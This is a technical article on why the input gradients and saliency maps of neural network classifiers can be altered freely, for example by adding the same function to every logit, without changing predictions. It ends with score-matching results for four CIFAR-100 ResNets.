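# Why input gradients of neural networks can be changed freely without changing predictions

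## What an input gradient is and what it is taken to show

The input gradient of a neural network is the vector of derivatives of one output with respect to each input value. Each entry is the rate at which the output would change if one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, changed slightly while the rest stayed fixed. Computing the whole vector takes a single backward pass, the same procedure used in training, so it takes little computation even for large images. Since the early 2010s, researchers have displayed input gradients as heatmaps and read them as explanations of individual predictions, and many later explanation methods also start from input gradients.

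Two networks can nevertheless make the same predictions and have very different input gradients, for two reasons. The last step of a classifier turns raw scores into probabilities and discards some of the information in the scores. The data also fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, so they do not determine how a network behaves elsewhere.

### Logits, probabilities and the loss

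Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B, and its score for class A is z_A = x₁² + 3x₂. At the input (2, 2), this score is 10. Raising x₁ to 2.01 raises the score to 10.0401, about four times the change in x₁. Raising x₂ to 2.01 instead raises the score to 10.03, three times the change in x₂. The input gradient of z_A at (2, 2) is therefore (4, 3). The gradient can differ at other inputs. At (1, 1) it is (2, 3), so the score there is more sensitive to x₂ than to x₁.

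A score of this kind is a logit, the raw number that a classifier produces for a class. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so p_A = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B)). Let the logit of class B be z_B = 3x₁ + x₂, which is 8 at (2, 2). Class A then has a probability of about 0.88 and class B about 0.12. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, which is 2 here, so logits of 110 and 108 would give the same result.

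Training compares the probabilities with the right answer, usually through the cross-entropy loss. For an input with one correct class, this loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of that class. It is zero when the probability is one and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. In the example, the loss is about 0.13 if A is correct.

Each of these quantities has its own input gradient. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) distinguishes the logit gradient, taken of a single class's logit, from the loss gradient, taken of the cross-entropy loss. In the example, the logit gradient of class A is (4, 3), so x₁ has the larger effect. The gradient of A's probability is about (0.105, 0.210) and the loss gradient is about (−0.12, −0.24), so x₂ has the larger effect on both. The order changes because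 the probability and the loss depend on the difference between the two logits. Per unit of increase, x₁ raises A's logit by 4 and B's by 3, which widens the difference by 1, while x₂ raises them by 3 and 1, which widens it by 2.

### From a gradient to a saliency map

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the standard argument for reading a gradient as an explanation. It starts with a linear classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance for the class. A deep network is far from linear, but near any given image it is approximated by a linear function (its first-order Taylor expansion) whose weights are the entries of the input gradient. Where an entry is large, a small change to that pixel changes the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues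 expected such pixels to lie on the object.

To turn the gradient into a picture, they took the absolute value of each derivative. A colour pixel has three channels and so three derivatives, and they kept the largest of the three absolute values. The result is a saliency map, an image with the same height and width as the original, in which brighter pixels have larger gradients.

Simonyan and colleagues' evidence that the saliency maps were informative came from the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs with class labels but no information about where the objects were. To locate an object, they used the saliency map to start a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4 per cent. The winner, which did train on object locations, reached 29.9 per cent, and their own fully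 supervised entry from the year before had reached 50.0 per cent on the same data. The network's gradients therefore carried information about where objects were, but this does not show which parts of the image the network used to classify them. A network may recognise boats partly by the water around them, and an accurate map of what it used would then extend well outside the box around the boat.

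Simonyan and colleagues differentiated logits rather than probabilities. They explained this choice when describing a companion technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's score. An optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, and they wanted images that showed the class itself.

Differentiating the logit has since become the convention for attribution methods, which score each input value by how much it mattered to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, treat the logit of the target class as the function to be explained when there are several classes. Software often does the same. Alber (2019), in a tutorial, builds the model without its final softmax before computing any saliency. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*,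 describe an R package that ignores the last activation function by default. There is also a practical reason to use the logit, because the gradient of a probability tends to vanish when the probability is close to zero or one, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) explain in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*

Exceptions are easy to find. The saliency routine in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, differentiates whatever function the user supplies, and the worked example in its code uses a model that returns class probabilities. Nain (2020), in *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients*, a Keras tutorial, also explains the softmax output. Lerma and Lucas themselves favour probabilities for methods that do not suffer from vanishing gradients. They argue that the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to determine the loss gradient,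 whereas with logits one would need the gradients for all the classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) treats the choice as open and criticises logit-based maps because they can highlight regions belonging to other classes. In the two-input example, the choice decides which input ranks higher, so a saliency map is hard to interpret without knowing which output was differentiated.

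### Two meanings of "matter"

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, stated and tested the assumption behind all such maps, which is that input values with larger gradient magnitudes are more relevant to the model's prediction than those with smaller ones. Their attribution scheme computes the gradient of the predicted class's logit and ranks the input values by gradient magnitude. In their view, more elaborate methods such as SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, rely on versions of the same assumption. Their experiments found ordinary image classifiers that grossly violate it.

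Calling an input "relevant" can mean that the output is sensitive to it, so that a small change in the input noticeably changes the output. It can also mean that the prediction relies on the input, so that the input's actual value is part of why the output came out as it did. A gradient measures sensitivity by definition, but that does not establish whether it also measures reliance.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity is about "what makes this image more/less a car?", while someone who wants an explanation usually asks what makes it a car at all. The paper scores each input by the square of its derivative, so the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient. In the two-input example, the total is 16 + 9 = 25, which measures how steeply the logit varies near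 (2, 2) and does not divide the logit's value of 10 between the inputs.

A linear score shows that an input's gradient can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. Let the score be 5x₁ + 0.1x₂, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 100. The gradient is (5, 0.1), so x₁ looks fifty times as important as x₂, but the whole score of 10 comes from x₂. Multiplying each derivative by its input value gives the correct contributions, 0 and 10. Montavon and colleagues show that for some networks, including those built from rectified linear units without bias terms, these products add up exactly to the output. Koenen and Wright classify the plain gradient under "output sensitivity", separately from methods that decompose the output.

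A sensitivity map of an image can highlight pixels that are not evidence for the prediction. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) discusses a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers hide part of the bird. Sensitivity is high on the flowers because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and probably raise the score, but the flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The map shows sensitivity accurately, and a viewer goes wrong only by reading it as a map of the evidence. When a predicted probability has saturated near one, a viewer can make the opposite mistake and conclude that no pixel matters, because the gradient is almost zero at every pixel even though the prediction must depend on some of them.

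### The data manifold

A gradient has an entry for every input value, but in real data the input values seldom all vary independently. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are the readings of two accurate thermometers in the same room. The readings always agree, so every data point lies on x₂ = x₁, a one-dimensional line in the two-dimensional plane of possible inputs. A lower-dimensional line or surface that the data lie on or near is called the data manifold.

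At the point (2, 2), the tangent direction is (1, 1), which runs along the line, and the normal direction is (1, −1), at right angles to it. A small tangent step leads to (2.1, 2.1), a slightly warmer room, while a small normal step leads to (2.1, 1.9), a pair of readings that never occurs. The gradient (4, 3) is the sum of a tangent part, (3.5, 3.5), and a normal part, (0.5, −0.5). The tangent part alone determines how the logit changes from one real input to a neighbouring one. The normal part determines how the logit changes as the two thermometers' readings move apart. The thermometers agree in every training example, so the data do little to determine this part.

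Checks on reliance can run into the same difficulty. An obvious way to test whether a model relies on x₂ is to set x₂ to zero and look at the output, but that moves the input from (2, 2) to (2, 0), well off the line. Sarpong and Commey point out that for data on exactly such a line, the analyst has to choose what it means for a feature to be absent.

Images are the case of most interest. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a point in a space of 1,024 dimensions, where nearly all points look like static. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes the widely held view that natural images gather around a surface of far fewer dimensions. The surface's tangent directions at a given image are the small changes that leave the picture looking natural. Several empirical studies support this view, but the exact shape of the surface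 is unknown for real photographs. To get a surface they could compute with, Bordt and colleagues generated handwritten digits from a model with ten internal coordinates. Each of these images has ten independent tangent directions and 1,014 normal ones, which are perpendicular to the surface. The tangent component of a vector pointing in a random direction would be only about a tenth of the vector's length.

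### Three senses of "the same predictions"

The claim that gradients can change while predictions stay the same depends on what "the same" means. In the strictest sense, which Srinivas and Fleuret use, two networks make the same predictions if they give identical probabilities on every possible input, including unrealistic ones such as static. Their probability gradients and loss gradients must then also be identical, because a derivative depends only on a function's values around a point. Their logits can still differ, because adding the same function of the input to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

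Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance as an axiom for attribution methods. Under this axiom, two networks that compute the same function on all inputs should receive the same attributions. They take the function to be a logit, so the axiom does not apply to two networks with equal probabilities but different logits. A logit gradient can therefore satisfy the axiom and still differ between classifiers that give the same probabilities on every input.

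In a looser sense, two functions make the same predictions if their outputs match on the data. For example, x₁ and x₂ are equal on the thermometer line and nowhere else. How much the slopes can differ depends on whether "the data" means the whole manifold or a finite list of examples. Two smooth functions that agree along the entire line also have the same slope along it, but if they agree only at a thousand separate points, their slopes at those points can differ in every direction.

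The loosest requirement is that outputs be nearly identical, for instance that two networks choose the same class for almost every test image or that their probabilities differ very little. A small difference in output does not limit the difference in slope. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000x₁) to a score never changes it by more than 0.001, but can change its derivative by as much as 10. Srinivas and Fleuret also observe that loss gradients can differ widely between models with similar loss values.

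In each sense, the comparison is between two models on the same input. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that most of the literature on unreliable saliency maps instead compares one model's explanations of two nearly identical images. The constructions that change the model differ in what they preserve. Adding the same function to every logit preserves all probabilities on all inputs, while exploiting a redundant feature preserves the outputs on the data. Retraining an image classifier to display a chosen explanation preserves the outputs only approximately.

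## Adding the same function to every logit

A common logit shift changes a classifier's logit gradients and preserves its probabilities exactly, on every possible input. Srinivas and Fleuret presented this observation at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021. They take a classifier with logits f₁ to f_C for its C classes, choose any function g that turns an input into a single number, and define a second classifier whose logit for each class i is f_i + g. In the softmax of the second classifier, the factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

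exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = exp(g) exp(f_i) / [exp(g) Σ_j exp(f_j)] = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j) = p_i

The cancellation happens separately at each input, so g can be a constant, a linear function or another neural network. Adding g leaves the probabilities, and therefore the losses, the same at every input, so their input gradients stay the same too. But the input gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g.

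The proof that Srinivas and Fleuret give works with the loss directly. When the correct class is i, the cross-entropy loss is −f_i + log Σ_j exp(f_j), and its gradient is

∇loss_i = −∇f_i + Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

Adding g to every logit contributes −∇g through the first term and ∇g times the sum of the probabilities through the second. The probabilities sum to one, so the two contributions cancel.

Suppose a classifier has two inputs and the logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0. Its probabilities depend only on x₁, and the gradient of f₁ is (2, 0). Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits gives 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂, and the gradient of the first becomes (2, 5). In a saliency map of the first logit, x₂ would now rank well above x₁, although x₂ still has no effect on any probability. The gradient of log p₁ stays the same. At the origin, where both classes have probability 0.5, it is (2, 0) − ½(2, 0) = (1, 0) before the shift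 and (2, 5) − ½(2, 5) − ½(0, 5) = (1, 0) after it.

In an image classifier, g could be a weighted sum of the pixel values whose weights form a picture of a cat. Adding g would then add the cat to every class's logit gradient at every input. Setting g = h − f₁ turns the first logit into any chosen function h, so one class's gradient map can be chosen freely. That choice determines the other classes' maps, because adding g to every logit doesn't change the differences between them.

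Adding the same function to every logit is the only change to the logits that preserves all the probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives log p_i = f_i − log Σ_j exp(f_j). If two classifiers have the same probabilities, their logits for class i differ by the difference between their log-sum terms, which is the same for every class.

### The fixed and free parts of a logit gradient

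Rearranging the formula for the loss gradient splits a logit gradient in two:

∇f_i = ∇log p_i + Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

The first part is the gradient of the class's log-probability, which the classifier's predictions determine completely. The second is the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients, and a shift adds ∇g to it. At the origin in the example, the original gradient splits as (2, 0) = (1, 0) + (1, 0) and the shifted one as (2, 5) = (1, 0) + (1, 5).

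The weighted average is the gradient of log Σ_j exp(f_j), and adding g to every logit adds g to this function. Choosing g = h − log Σ_j exp(f_j) therefore makes the weighted average equal to ∇h, for any differentiable h. At a single input, ∇h can be any vector. Over a whole region, the only restriction is that the vectors at different inputs must be gradients of the same function.

The split also gives a test of whether an input favours a class. Increasing the input raises p_i only if the derivative of f_i with respect to that input exceeds the weighted average of the derivatives of all the logits. *ECSEL* (2026) derives this condition for proportional changes in a feature, in a classifier whose logits are explicit equations. A class's probability can fall even when its logit gradient has a positive entry for that input, because increasing the input may raise the logit of a likelier class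 faster.

Because the fixed part is close to zero when the classifier is confident, the free part can account for most of the logit gradient. In the classifier with z_A = x₁² + 3x₂ and z_B = 3x₁ + x₂, class A has a probability of 0.88 at (2, 2) and a logit gradient of (4, 3). The free part is the probability-weighted average of the two logit gradients, about (3.88, 2.76), and the fixed part is the remaining (0.12, 0.24). These proportions depend on the choice of average. With the plain average, (3.5, 2), the fixed part is (0.5, 1). Both splits are valid, so we can't say that a definite percentage of a saliency map is meaningless. In both, the fixed part is twice as large for x₂ as for x₁.

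### What a shift leaves unchanged

Probabilities, log-probabilities and differences between logits all survive a common logit shift, and so do their gradients. Mean-centred logits, which result from subtracting the average of all the logits from each one, survive it too. The predicted class stays the same because the shift preserves the order of the logits. For the example with g = 5x₂, the gradients at the origin are:

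| Quantity | Gradient before the shift | Gradient after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| f₂ | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Mean logit | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| f₁ − f₂ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| f₁ minus the mean logit | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| log p₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| p₁ | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The shift also undermines Simonyan and colleagues' reason for differentiating logits. They wanted to show evidence for a class and not evidence against the others, but a softmax classifier's predictions do not separate the two. With g = −2x₁, the example's logits become 0 and −2x₁. The apparent evidence for the first class becomes apparent evidence against the second, while all the probabilities stay the same.

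Deleting pixels and measuring the change in the logit does not expose the problem, because that change includes the change in g. In the shifted example, changing x₂ from 1 to 0 lowers the first logit by 5, which seems to confirm the map. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend that deletion tests measure changes in probability or accuracy.

DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares a network's activations with those on a reference input, corrects for this problem. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) points out that a neuron feeding every logit with the same weight has no effect on the softmax output. To give such a neuron a score of zero, the method subtracts the neuron's average weight across the classes from each of its last-layer weights. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) makes the equivalent correction to the scores by subtracting the mean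 contribution to all classes. Both corrections give an attribution of the mean-centred logit.

A classifier with a single output does not have this freedom. Many two-class networks compute one number z and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This function is invertible, z = log(p / (1 − p)), so the probabilities determine z at every input and therefore also its gradient. For example, if z = 2x₁, adding 5x₂ raises the probability at (0, 1) from 0.5 to 0.993. A softmax classifier's logits can be shifted without changing its predictions because it uses C logits to produce C probabilities that must add to one, which is one more logit than it needs. A network that directly predicts a quantity such as a price has no extra output, so its predictions also determine its gradient.

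### Differentiating a quantity that a shift cannot change

An obvious response to Srinivas and Fleuret is to differentiate the probabilities instead of single logits, and Lerma and Lucas argue for this. In their example, every logit has derivative K₁ with respect to one input variable and K₂ with respect to another. Neither variable affects the probabilities locally, so both have entries of zero in the probability gradient, but their entries in the logit gradient are K₁ and K₂, which can be any numbers. Lerma and Lucas suggest that two training runs could produce equivalent classifiers, one with K₁ much larger than K₂ and the other with the reverse, so that saliency maps computed from the logits would contradict each other. They do not exhibit two such networks.

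Lerma and Lucas respond to the objection that a logit is a legitimate thing to explain and that its gradient describes it correctly. They argue that treating logits as the intended output would require training them towards their own target values. Standard loss functions that accept logits apply a softmax internally and compare the resulting probabilities with the labels, so the labels do not constrain the part shared by all the logits.

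Probability and loss gradients still have the drawback of vanishing on confident inputs. The fixed part of the logit gradient is also

∇log p_i = (1 − p_i) × (∇f_i − the weighted average of the other classes' logit gradients)

where the weights are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add to one. In the two-class example, the gradient of log p₁ is (1, 0) at the origin. At (5, 0), where p₁ is about 0.99995, it is roughly (0.00009, 0), while the gradient of f₁ − f₂ is (2, 0) at both points. The DeepLIFT paper of 2017 prefers logits for a similar reason: when the output saturates, a stronger contribution to the logit does not always produce a higher score.

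Saturation harms some uses of the gradient more than others. The factor 1 − p_i multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, so it doesn't change a heatmap rescaled to its own maximum. It has more effect on comparisons between images and averages over a dataset, because the images the model is least confident about dominate. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), another machine-learning conference, made this point in favour of a method that differentiates the logit, noting that loss gradients would concentrate on the examples the model gets most wrong.

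Srinivas and Fleuret also worry that random noise from training could swamp the loss gradient on confident inputs. Noise added to the loss itself could do this. But noise in the logits reaches the loss gradient multiplied by the same factor of 1 − p_i as everything else, so in the two-class case higher confidence does not by itself make the noise relatively larger.

Lerma and Lucas also tried log-probabilities, mainly with Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from gradients at a late hidden layer, and with their own variant, RSI Grad-CAM. In preliminary tests, the maps seldom differed noticeably from those for probabilities. This is expected for Grad-CAM, because ∇p_i = p_i ∇log p_i, so on a single input the two gradients differ only by the constant factor p_i. RSI Grad-CAM combines gradients from a sequence of inputs on which p_i varies, and in their example its maps did differ. Methods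 that average gradients along a path, such as Integrated Gradients, are also affected by the added function if they use the gradient of a logit.

Some gradients avoid both saturation and shifts. One is the gradient of the log-odds, log(p_i / (1 − p_i)), which equals ∇log p_i divided by 1 − p_i and does not shrink on confident inputs. The gradients of mean-centred logits and of the difference between two logits, a common choice in work on language models, do not saturate either. With two classes, all these gradients point in the same direction and rank the inputs identically.

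With three or more classes, the gradients of the log-probability and the mean-centred logit can disagree about which input matters most. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph the probabilities 0.60 for husky, 0.39 for wolf and 0.01 for teapot, and the logit gradients of these classes are (3, 2), (3, 0) and (−3, 2). The gradient of the husky's log-probability is (0.06, 0.78), so x₂ matters most. The gradient of its mean-centred logit is about (2, 0.67), so x₁ matters most. The log-probability mostly compares the husky with the wolf, and their logit gradients differ only in x₂, whereas the mean-centred logit gives the teapot as much weight as the wolf. Adding the same function to every logit changes neither gradient, and which one is appropriate depends on what the user wants to compare the husky with.

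*Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method for explaining why a classifier chose one class over the others. The reviewers found that the explanation is more closely tied to the prediction when the backward pass starts from the softmax output, which compares the classes, than when it starts from the logits. They reimplemented the method with some corrections and extended it to Vision Transformers, with good results. Some attribution methods needed changes first, such as removing a step that discards negative values.

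### A small sine wave in the loss

To show that loss gradients are unreliable too, Srinivas and Fleuret add a sine wave of small height ε and high frequency m to the loss. If the wave is ε sin(m(x₁ + … + x_D)) for an input with D values, it changes the loss by at most ε and each derivative by at most mε, so the absolute changes in the derivatives can add up to mεD. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 input values, so with ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000 this sum can reach 3,072 while the loss changes by at most 0.001.

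A classifier cannot implement the construction exactly as stated, because cross-entropy loss is never negative and subtracting 0.001 from a loss of 0.0001 would make it negative. Adding the wave to every logit would not change the probabilities, since a common shift cancels, but adding it to one logit works. In the running example, f₁ becomes 2x₁ + 0.001 sin(10,000x₂) and f₂ stays at 0. No probability changes by more than 0.00025 at any input, but at the origin the gradient of f₁ changes from (2, 0) to (2, 10), and the gradient of log p₁ changes from (1, 0) to (1, 5).

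In slides for the paper, Srinivas and Fleuret state that gradients taken after the softmax can also be arbitrary. This is true only if predictions that differ slightly count as the same.

The sine wave also needs very steep ripples, and averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input removes most of their effect. If two functions never differ by more than ε, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, then each of their averaged derivatives can differ by at most about 0.8ε/s. With ε = 0.001 and s = 0.01, this limit is 0.08, compared with a difference of 5 at the origin before averaging. Averaging does not remove the effect of a smooth common shift such as 5x₂, whose gradient is (0, 5) everywhere. A shift-proof output protects against the common shift but not against the sine wave.

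### Whether training produces shifts by accident

Nobody adds a function to the logits of an ordinary classifier on purpose, so the practical importance of shifts depends on whether training creates them. Training can easily do so through the last layer of a typical network, which computes f_i = w_i·h + b_i, where h is the vector of features from the earlier layers, and w_i and b_i are the weights and bias for class i. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) points out that adding the same vector c to every w_i adds the same shift, g = c·h, to every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the earlier layers are fixed, changing the last layer can produce only shifts that are linear in the features, a much smaller set than the arbitrary functions of the general argument.

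Gradient descent does not move the weights in this direction. For one training example, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w_i is (p_i − y_i)h, where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, the three derivatives are −0.3h, 0.2h and 0.1h, which add to zero. The derivatives always add to zero because the probabilities and the labels both add to one. Each update therefore leaves the sum of the weight vectors, and so their mean w̄, unchanged.

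Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this as a conservation law, comparable to those that follow from symmetries in physics. They then add weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The gradient of the loss doesn't change the sum of the weight vectors, so weight decay makes the sum shrink exponentially, whatever the training data. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ. The predicted curves almost perfectly matched those measured in the last layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network, during 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet. With very strong momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, the sum oscillated, as their theory also predicted.

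This result is reassuring for logit gradients. The mean logit is w̄·h plus a constant, so once w̄ has decayed to zero, the mean logit is the same for every input and its gradient is zero. Each logit gradient then equals the gradient of the mean-centred logit, which the probabilities determine. A different g would still give the same predictions, but training has led to one particular choice.

The decay can be slow, however. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.005, less than 1 per cent of the initial sum remains after 10,000 steps. With a decay strength of 0.0001, about 90 per cent remains. Without weight decay, w̄ keeps its random initial value. If the initial weight vectors are independent and have mean zero, w̄ typically starts out shorter than any one of them by a factor of √C. That is about 3 per cent of their length with 1,000 classes and 32 per cent with ten.

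The cancellation also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the most widely used optimiser for language models, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of that weight's gradient size. The raw gradients still add to zero over the classes, but the rescaled updates generally do not. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, analyse this effect in language models, where the classes are the vocabulary's tokens (words and pieces of words) and each token's embedding is its weight vector in the last layer. Rare tokens have small gradients, which Adam scales up relative to those of frequent tokens, so the mean embedding drifts away from zero.

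Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured the drift as the ratio of the mean embedding's length to the average length of the embeddings. In a model with 125 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the ratio was 0.82 with Adam. It fell to 0.03 with Coupled Adam, a modified version that uses the same scaling for all tokens, and to 0.02 when they trained the embeddings by plain gradient descent with momentum. In their largest model, with 2.6 billion parameters and 210 billion training tokens, the ratio was 0.41 with Adam and 0.14 with Coupled Adam, and the test losses were nearly equal, at 2.131 and 2.129. These models also use the embeddings to read their input, which they suspect is why some drift remains under Coupled Adam. A long mean embedding makes a large common shift possible, but the shift's gradient also depends on how the features h respond to the input, which these ratios do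 not measure.

Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, found that the shift shared by all of an image classifier's logits can vary with visible properties of the image. They trained a generator to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a classifier's logits alone, then added a constant to every logit to see how the reconstruction changed. For a robust ResNet-152, a network trained to resist small changes to its input, constants between −0.3 and 0.3 mainly altered contrast and sharpness. They also affected shape slightly, and in one hockey scene three players merged into one. The effect was much weaker for a ResNet-152 with standard training.

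In a second experiment, which did not need the generator, Teterwak and colleagues brightened or darkened photographs and fitted the constant that, when added to every logit, would best restore each photograph's original logits. With a least-squares fit, this constant equals the drop in the mean logit. It grew steadily with brightness in the robust network, but rose and then fell in the standard one. Sharpening the images increased it in both networks, by much more in the robust one. The researchers note that the loss does not reward a classifier for encoding brightness or sharpness in a shift shared by all logits, and they attribute the pattern to a bias in the training procedure.

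The mean logit varies with brightness, which implies that w̄ had not reached zero in these networks. Their raw logit gradients therefore contain a component that does not affect the probabilities. The size of this component is harder to judge. A shift of 0.3 in each of 1,000 logits moves the logit vector by about 9.5, while the robust network's logit vectors for images of one class lay on average about 44 from their class mean. One extra backward pass through a network gives the gradient of its mean logit, which can be compared with the gradient of the class's own logit. Subtracting w̄ from every weight vector in the last layer removes the component without changing any prediction.

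## CIFAR-100 classifiers trained to model the density of their images

Adding the same function of the input to every logit can turn a class's logit gradient into almost any pattern, yet saliency maps from ordinary image classifiers often have a recognisable structure. Srinivas and Fleuret cite earlier studies in which these maps matched people's intuition about which pixels were important and helped predict how a network would respond to larger changes in the image. The softmax does not require these properties. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an ordinary classifier's logits may also unintentionally describe which images are common, and that this gives the gradients their structure.

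### The density implied by the logits

A probability density over images is high for the kinds of image that occur often and low for static. Exponentiating a function of the input and dividing by its integral over all possible inputs gives a density, as long as the integral is finite. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, do this with a classifier's logits. They define the joint density of an input x and a class i as

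p(x, i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z

where the constant Z makes the total over all inputs and classes equal to one. Summing over the classes gives the density of the input alone, p(x) = Σ_j exp(f_j(x)) / Z. Dividing p(x, i) by p(x) gives the probability of class i for that input. Z cancels, and the result is the ordinary softmax.

Srinivas and Fleuret call this the implicit density model of the classifier. Among inputs of class i, the density is p(x | i) = exp(f_i(x)) / Z_i, where Z_i is another constant. Its logarithm is f_i(x) − log Z_i, and a constant has no gradient, so

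∇log p(x | i) = ∇f_i(x)

Statisticians call the gradient of a log-density the score. On this reading, a logit gradient is the score of one class's density and points towards inputs more typical of that class.

The free part of a logit gradient also acquires a meaning. It is the gradient of log Σ_j exp(f_j), which equals log p(x) plus a constant, so

∇f_i = ∇log p_i + ∇log p(x)

Adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the density of each input by exp(g(x)), up to a constant, without changing the class probabilities. In the classifier with logits 2x₁ and 0, suppose both inputs range from 0 to 1. The points (0, 0) and (0, 1) then have equal density. Adding 5x₂ to both logits makes (0, 1) about 148 times as dense as (0, 0), while each class keeps a probability of 0.5 at both points. A suitable g can produce any positive density, so the class probabilities don't constrain p(x).

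Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits, and they train it deliberately. Their joint energy-based models (JEMs) combine the usual cross-entropy with a second objective that raises p(x) on real images and lowers it on images sampled from the model. ("Energy" means minus an unnormalised log-density.) On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a JEM reached 72.2 per cent accuracy, against 74.2 per cent for the same architecture without the second objective. A single network can therefore classify images and model their density with a modest loss of accuracy.

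Srinivas and Fleuret propose that, in networks not trained to model density, logit gradients are easier to interpret the more closely each class's implicit density matches the real one. Bordt and colleagues consider this more explicit than the idea that good gradients lie along the data manifold, because it specifies what the gradient should be. They also connect the two ideas by arguing that if the data gather uniformly around a surface, a classifier with the right density has gradients along that surface. In the thermometer example with small reading errors, the density peaks on the line x₂ = x₁ and falls away on both sides, so the score there has no component perpendicular to the line.

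### Score matching

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret needed a way to improve or worsen the fit of the density. Z is an integral over thousands of dimensions, which rules out computing the density itself. They used score matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005 and that works with gradients alone. It minimises the average of

½ ‖∇log p_model − ∇log p_data‖²

over the data. The second gradient is unknown, but expanding the square leaves only one term that involves both gradients. Since p_data ∇log p_data = ∇p_data, integration by parts turns that term into an average of second derivatives of the model. The objective becomes, up to a constant, the average of

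trace(∇²log p_model) + ½ ‖∇log p_model‖²

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input value. Making it negative puts the data at peaks of the density, while the other term keeps the peaks from becoming too steep. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's log-density is −ax²/2 plus a constant. The objective is then −a + a²/2, which is smallest at a = 1, the correct value.

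For a classifier, log p_model is the logit of the image's own class. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 second derivatives to add up, and the standard estimate of their sum needs two backward passes for each random sample. Srinivas and Fleuret replace it with a comparison between the logit on a noisy copy of the image and the logit on the original:

trace(∇²f_i) ≈ (2/σ²) × the average of [f_i(x + v) − f_i(x)]

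Here v is Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation σ. Because v and −v are equally likely, the contribution from the slope of f_i averages to zero, so the average difference reflects the curvature. The estimate needs only one extra forward pass per sample. Its variance is higher than the standard estimate's, by up to 4‖∇f_i‖²/σ² for a quadratic function, but score matching keeps the gradient small.

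With a finite set of images, the objective has a degenerate solution in which a narrow spike of density on each training image sends the trace to minus infinity. Adding noise to the inputs, the usual remedy, did not help, so the training objective also included a small penalty on the square of the trace. A smooth approximation replaced the network's rectified linear units, because a piecewise linear network has second derivatives of zero almost everywhere.

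They trained one network to worsen the fit by increasing the trace up to a limit of 1,000, a method they call anti-score-matching. They trained another with only a penalty on the size of its gradient, known as gradient-norm regularisation.

### Results for four ResNets

All four networks were 18-layer ResNets, a common type of convolutional network. Srinivas and Fleuret compared their densities partly by generating images from them, starting from random inputs and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues had used much the same procedure to visualise classes. Under the density interpretation, it searches for the peaks of p(x | i). The GAN-test score is the accuracy of a separately trained classifier on the generated images.

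| Training | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60 | 80.07 |

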